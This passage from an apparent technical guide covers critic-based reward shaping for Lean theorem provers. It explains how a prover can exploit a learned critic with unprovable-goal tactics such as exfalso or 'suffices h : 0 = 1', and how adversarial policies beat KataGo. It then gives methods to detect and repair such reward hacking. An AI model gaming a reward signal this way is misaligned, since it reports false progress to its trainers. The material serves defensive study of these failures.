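**Φ(s) = m(s) − λσ(s)**

The shaping reward is still γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and with a final potential of zero, the critics can't change which policy is optimal. This also holds if Φ is the minimum of the critics' values, or if the code sets negative values to zero, which is useful because a large penalty can make the value negative.

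Subtracting the penalty separately at every step usually breaks the guarantee. Suppose the code uses the plain mean as the potential and then deducts λσ for each new state:

**F = γm(s') − m(s) − λσ(s')**

The changes in m still cancel over a whole attempt, but the deductions add up. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the total is −m(s₀) minus λ times the sum of σ over all the states visited, so it depends on the route and its length.

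For example, let λ = 1 and w = 0.1, and suppose an honest attempt takes 40 tactics through states with an average σ of 0.10. The deductions total 4, which lowers the reward by 0.40. Giving up immediately avoids them. If the attempt has a 30% chance of finishing the proof, its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 relative to giving up, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives up immediately. With the penalty inside the potential, the same attempt earns 0.30 more than giving up.

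Retraining one of the critics changes both m and σ, so it changes the penalized value, as does changing λ during training. Some uncertainty estimates are also random and can give the same state a different value each time. The earlier rule for changing potentials therefore applies to the whole penalized value. The code should calculate this value once, when the prover reaches the state, and store it.

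Under the guarantee, the penalty can change only how quickly and smoothly the prover learns. It matters more for rewards without the guarantee, such as one based on the value of an attempt's last state. With w = 0.5, the penalty would lower that reward from 0.30 to 0.19 for stopping at the rare-lemma state, but only from 0.40 to 0.39 for stopping at the `exfalso` state. Even a well-chosen λ therefore leaves the original exploit almost as rewarding as before until the critics' training data includes the dead end.

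## Testing a hardened critic and responding when the gap widens

A critic that has learned to reject `exfalso` will do well on any test built from the old prover's states, because its new training data describes those states. A different policy may find a different mistake. On a + b = b + a, for example, Lean also accepts this tactic:

```
suffices h : 0 = 1 by omega
```

The prover derives the theorem from the assumption that 0 = 1, which leaves `0 = 1` as the new goal. That goal is as unprovable as `False`, but a critic that has only learned to give `False` a low score may still rate it 0.80.

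### Training a new policy to fool the critic

Ordinary held-out accuracy can't rule this out, because the held-out states come from policies that had no incentive to find the mistake. A better test trains a policy that does:

1. Freeze the hardened critic.
2. Take a copy of the prover from before reinforcement learning, so that it has never trained against a critic.
3. Train this copy with the critic value of its last unfinished state as the only reward. Finishing a proof earns nothing extra.
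4. At regular intervals, sample the unfinished states where its attempts end.
5. Run a separate, frozen prover from those states with the usual search budget, and count the proofs that the kernel accepts.
6. Record the critic value, the success rate and the compute used so far.

The frozen prover should be the one whose results the critic's labels describe. The new policy has not been trained to finish proofs, so its failures would be poor evidence about the states it reaches.

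The reward has to be the critic value itself, or the penalized value if the prover will receive that. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would leave the new policy nothing to learn, so any critic would pass the test.

If the critic is accurate, the policy can raise its reward only by reaching states from which the frozen prover really can finish. Critic value and proof success then rise together. A failed test might look like this (these numbers are illustrative, as are all later ones not attributed to a named study):

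| Critic | Policy that reached the states | Critic value | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old policy | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Hardened | Old policy | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hardened | New policy | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The third row shows that the critic has learned to recognise the old exploit but is still easy to fool. The second row alone would suggest that the repair had worked.

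Part of the test needs no proof attempts. If the new policy starts from a theorem with a known refutation, such as a + b = b + a + 1, every state it reaches is a dead end, because finishing the proof from any of them would prove a false theorem. The correct value of every state is therefore zero, and any high value is a mistake. The test still needs true theorems, because a critic might recognise false theorems but miss an `exfalso` that leaves a true one with an unprovable goal.

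A pass means little unless the new policy trained for long enough. One useful measure is the compute the new policy needs to open a gap of 0.10. If it can't do this with the compute planned for the prover run, the real prover probably won't either, since only part of the prover's reward comes from the critic. The states from a successful attack can be added to the critic's training data, but the next test needs another new policy.

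### The attacks on KataGo

Researchers have run tests like this on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo's value network predicts the winner from a position, much as a critic predicts whether a proof will succeed. KataGo combines these predictions with tree search, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

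In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. They then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

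A new adversary trained against the patched version of KataGo won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary won 72% of 50 games even when an unpatched KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

Both adversaries play so badly that they lose to human amateurs. The second beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically gives itself over a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its predictions are much more accurate in self-play, so a test on held-out self-play games would have missed the problem.

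In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version at 32 visits. After further training with about half as much compute as the original attack, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' training on ring positions, which had continued in the meantime. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

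| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks took much less compute than training the defenders. The adversary with the 91% win rate used 6% as much compute as its opponent, and the one with the 81% win rate used less than 5%. The one that won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits used 26%.

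After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, so a developer who tested it only against those would have concluded that the defence worked. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these easy to counter, but KataGo failed to recognise them. The 91% adversary used a new kind of attack that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

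The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But an attack can also fail because of a problem with the adversary. In three of the nine rounds the adversary did poorly, and Tseng and colleagues think it had got stuck, because the versions of KataGo from those rounds were probably no more robust than the final one. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a critic is robust, and the test should use several random seeds and starting policies. The adversaries that won 91% and 81% of games both started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had settled on the ring attack.

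Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. If the same is true of critics, a plan should use most of its compute to find new attacks rather than to retrain the critic.

Go is a harsher setting than proof search in some respects. An adversary in Go trains only to beat its opponent, whereas a prover also earns reward for finished proofs, so it has less reason to exploit the critic on theorems it can solve. The adversaries could also query KataGo's network while planning each move, while a prover may receive critic values only for the states it visits.

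Other differences favour the attacker in Lean. A Go player has a limited set of legal moves, but a prover can write an almost unlimited variety of tactics. KataGo's search also corrects some of its value network's mistakes, whereas a critic's value usually goes into the reward without any search to correct it.

Proof search has a large advantage over Go because the kernel can check a refutation of a bad state, and Go has no practical equivalent for most positions. A fooled critic also can't get a false theorem accepted, whereas KataGo loses the game when it is fooled. The win rates therefore don't indicate how often a prover would exploit a critic, but they do show that a learned value can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

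### Provers trained without a critic's reward

Even a critic that survives these attacks may not be worth its compute, because several strong provers have trained without one. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave each complete proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems and learned from how the proofs of the same theorem compared. Early in training, the reward also penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan, so during that period it didn't depend only on Lean's verification.

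*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) also describes a binary reward from the Lean compiler. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives its reward only after Lean has compiled the full proof. *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses a variant of the group method that Ren and colleagues use. It penalizes overlong outputs and has no learned progress reward.

The word "critic" can refer to two different things here, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has neither. When Ren and colleagues say their training method needs no critic model, they mean a network that predicts the expected reward so that training can subtract it. A proof-progress critic used for shaping adds to the reward instead.

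With 32 attempts per problem, the largest DeepSeek model solved 82.4% of miniF2F and the largest Goedel model solved 88.1%, so a prover can be strong without a learned progress reward. But none of these results comes from comparing the same prover with and without such a reward, so they don't show that critics are useless.

The choice of training problems also matters. Ren and colleagues kept only problems their model could already solve some of the time. *Goedel-Prover-V2* used problems with a success rate above zero and at most 75%. Both choices make sense when only finished proofs earn reward, but they leave out the theorems on which a critic could help most.

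Sampling more attempts per theorem also reduces the need for a critic. A theorem with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 28% chance of being proved at least once in 32 attempts, compared with about 8% in eight.

Both projects also rewarded partial progress in other ways. Ren and colleagues had a large general-purpose model break hard theorems into lemmas and added the lemmas to the training problems. The Goedel team took unsolved goals from failed proofs and used them as new problems, along with their negations because a goal might be false. Each lemma has its own kernel-checked reward. If a failed proof contained the `exfalso` state, the extracted problem would be a false theorem, and the prover would earn nothing from it until it proved the negation. Training on lemmas is a serious alternative to a critic, although it depends on finding lemmas of the right difficulty.

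*Leanabell-Prover-V2* reports that rewards built from Lean's detailed feedback had not yet produced favourable results, which is a little evidence against detailed rewards. Those rewards didn't use a learned critic, so detailed rewards that do use one still need to be tested directly.

### Comparing the repairs at equal compute

A fair experiment gives every version of the prover the same starting model, training theorems and total compute. Seven versions are enough to test each repair separately:

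| Version | Reward | Extra compute to count |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel only | Finished proofs | None |
| Original critic | Proofs plus critic value, fixed weight | Training and running the critic |
| Limited reward | The same, with a cap and a falling weight | Measuring the value gap |
| Hard negatives | Critic retrained on failed searches | Retries and refutations |
| Relabeling | Critic retrained on new outcomes | New proof attempts |
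| Ensemble | Critic value minus an uncertainty penalty | Training and running several critics |
| Combination | All four repairs | All of the above |

The critic's value should enter the reward in a form that can change what the prover learns, such as the value of an attempt's last state. If the shaping reward cancels out of training, the experiment will show no difference between a good critic and a bad one.

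Comparing the two versions at equal compute instead of equal training steps can change the result considerably. If labels and critics use 20% of the combination's compute, the kernel-only version gets 25% more prover training. Lean runs mostly on CPUs and neural networks on GPUs, so adding up the total requires a fixed exchange rate between the two, such as their rental prices. The total should also include compute used to choose λ, caps and schedules, and the kernel-only version should get the same amount for its own tuning.

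The test theorems must be absent from the training data of both the prover and the critic. Wang and colleagues removed training examples that shared ten consecutive tokens with any benchmark, and didn't use benchmark results to choose between models. This filter can miss a reworded version of a theorem, so it helps to add problems to the test set that were written after the training data was collected.

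Published scores are a poor substitute for this experiment. For example, Ren and colleagues report that their largest model solved 49 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts per problem, while *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports 47 for the same model. The two papers also give different sizes for the benchmark, 658 and 644 problems.

Evaluators should report success at both a small and a large number of attempts per theorem. The Goedel team found that late in training, success with one attempt rose while success with 32 attempts fell, because the model's proofs had become less varied. They partly reversed this by averaging the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version. A critic that made a prover repeat one reliable kind of proof could likewise appear to raise success at one attempt and lower it at 32.

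Both budgets should limit compute instead of the number of tactics. Otherwise, a prover that packs many operations into each tactic, as Wang and colleagues' prover did, gets more compute than its competitors.

Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, then with five runs per version, a difference between two versions has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. Ren and colleagues give standard deviations for individual trained models, such as 0.6 points at 32 attempts, which leave out the variation between training runs.

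Seven versions with five seeds each make 35 runs. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning took 60 GPU-days, so 35 runs of that size would take 2,100. Their evaluation on miniF2F took about 3 hours on 32 GPUs and 800 CPU cores, so evaluating 35 models would add 140 GPU-days. It would take less compute to run all seven versions at a tenth of the length and then run just the kernel-only version, the original critic and the combination at full length. The full-length runs are necessary because some exploits appear only late in training.

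The final report should give success rates on all held-out theorems and on the hard ones separately, along with the value gap and the resources used to produce labels. A small gap isn't enough to justify using a critic, since a critic that gives every proof state the same score can also have a small gap, despite being useless. Training with both the critic and the kernel should replace kernel-only training only if the resulting prover proves more theorems for the same total compute.

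### Finding out why the gap has widened

Exploitation is only one reason for a value gap to grow. The training theorems may have become harder, the search budget may have changed, or the proof checker may be faulty. Each has its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty checker | Recheck archived proofs and invalid proofs | Valid proofs fail or invalid ones pass |
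| Changed budget | Repeat old attempts with the old prover and settings | The old success rate doesn't return |
| Harder theorems | Measure the gap on a fixed set of theorems | The gap there hasn't changed |
| Exploitation | Compare with a prover trained without the critic's reward | The gap grows only with the critic's reward |

Running the tests in the table's order makes sense because checking stored proofs takes minutes, while training a control prover takes days.

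A checker can widen the gap by rejecting valid proofs or narrow it by accepting invalid ones, so a sudden improvement needs investigating too. For example, *Leanabell-Prover* ignores compiler warnings if compilation and verification succeed, which is safe only if verification checks for `sorry` separately.

Unusual patterns among new proofs are another reason to recheck them. Ren and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model proved 13 PutnamBench problems that their 671-billion-parameter model didn't, often with two facts about cardinal numbers that never appeared in the larger model's proofs. The researchers interpret this as a skill that emerged from reinforcement learning, but a flaw in the checking setup could produce the same pattern, so an independent checker should verify any such cluster.

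The effective search budget can shrink without anyone changing the settings. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* allows 15 seconds to verify each proof and counts longer runs as failures. If the typical tactic takes almost three times as long to run, as it did late in Wang and colleagues' training, only about a third as many tactics fit in that limit. Slower tactics or a busier machine can therefore turn successes into timeouts even though the critic is no worse.

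The average gap can widen when the share of hard theorems grows, even if neither the prover nor the critic has changed. In the earlier example with 400 states, the gap was 0.08 on easy theorems and 0.60 on hard ones. If the share of states from hard theorems rises from a quarter to a half, the average gap grows from 0.21 to 0.34 and the success rate drops from 0.41 to 0.29. This can easily happen when the training code switches to harder problems as the prover improves.

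Some of those new problems may be false. The Goedel team had people check a sample of the unsolved problems in an earlier dataset, and over 80% were incorrect translations of the original mathematics. A high critic value on a false theorem is still an error, but it doesn't mean the prover has learned to exploit the critic.

When the other tests are inconclusive, the control prover can help show whether the critic is being exploited. A fall in proof success isn't enough to establish this. *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that accuracy jumped and regressed during training, even though no progress critic was used. If the gap grows only in the prover that receives the critic's reward, on the same theorems and at the same budget, exploitation is by far the most likely explanation. Refuting that prover's highest-rated states can then show what the exploit is.

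### A run over five checkpoints

Suppose a prover trains with a hardened critic and an initial shaping weight of 0.10. At each checkpoint, the team makes one proof attempt from each of 1,600 states, all from different theorems. This takes about 13 CPU-hours at 30 CPU-seconds per attempt. A control prover trained without the critic's reward has a gap of 0.03 at the first four checkpoints. Under the earlier rule, the team starts to lower the weight when the gap has risen by 0.07 more than the control's, and sets it to zero when that difference reaches 0.17.

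| Checkpoint | Critic value | Proof success | Gap | New shaping weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At checkpoint 2, the critic value and proof success have risen by similar amounts. The gap has grown by 0.01, which is less than its standard error, so training continues unchanged.

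At checkpoint 3, the critic value has risen by another 0.10 but proof success by only 0.02. The gap has grown by 0.09 relative to the control, which is too much to be noise with 1,600 states. The team lowers the weight to 0.08, finds nothing wrong with the checker, budget or theorem mix, and starts relabeling the highest-rated states. Proof success hasn't fallen, so the team has no reason yet to discard the policy.

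By checkpoint 4, proof success has fallen by 0.09 while the critic value has risen by 0.08. The team sets the critic's weight in the reward to zero and restores the policy from checkpoint 2, the last one before the gap widened. Continuing from checkpoint 4 with the weight at zero would be riskier, because the policy might keep using the exploit on hard theorems even when it is no longer rewarded.

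If proof success had instead risen to 0.44 at checkpoint 4, keeping the policy would make sense, because restoring an earlier one would lose real progress. The weight would still go to zero until the critic had new labels.

The team retrains the critic on the states from checkpoints 3 and 4 because they contain the exploit. The policy shouldn't learn from those attempts again, so the team removes them from the policy's stored training data and keeps only the finished proofs. The team then trains a new policy to fool the retrained critic, using as much compute as the rest of the run will take. The new policy fails to open a gap of 0.10 from any of three starting points.

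Training resumes from checkpoint 2 with a weight of 0.05, half the original, as a precaution because the first critic had also passed its tests. At checkpoint 5, proof success is 0.41 and the gap is 0.02. The new gap can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because a different critic produced it, so the team remeasures the control's gap and uses the results as a new baseline.

The team should stop using the critic as a reward if new policies keep exploiting it after two or three rounds of retraining, or if the gap opens again at the lower weight. It should also stop if kernel-only training proves as many hard theorems with the same compute. The critic can still help choose which states to search, where its mistakes do less harm.
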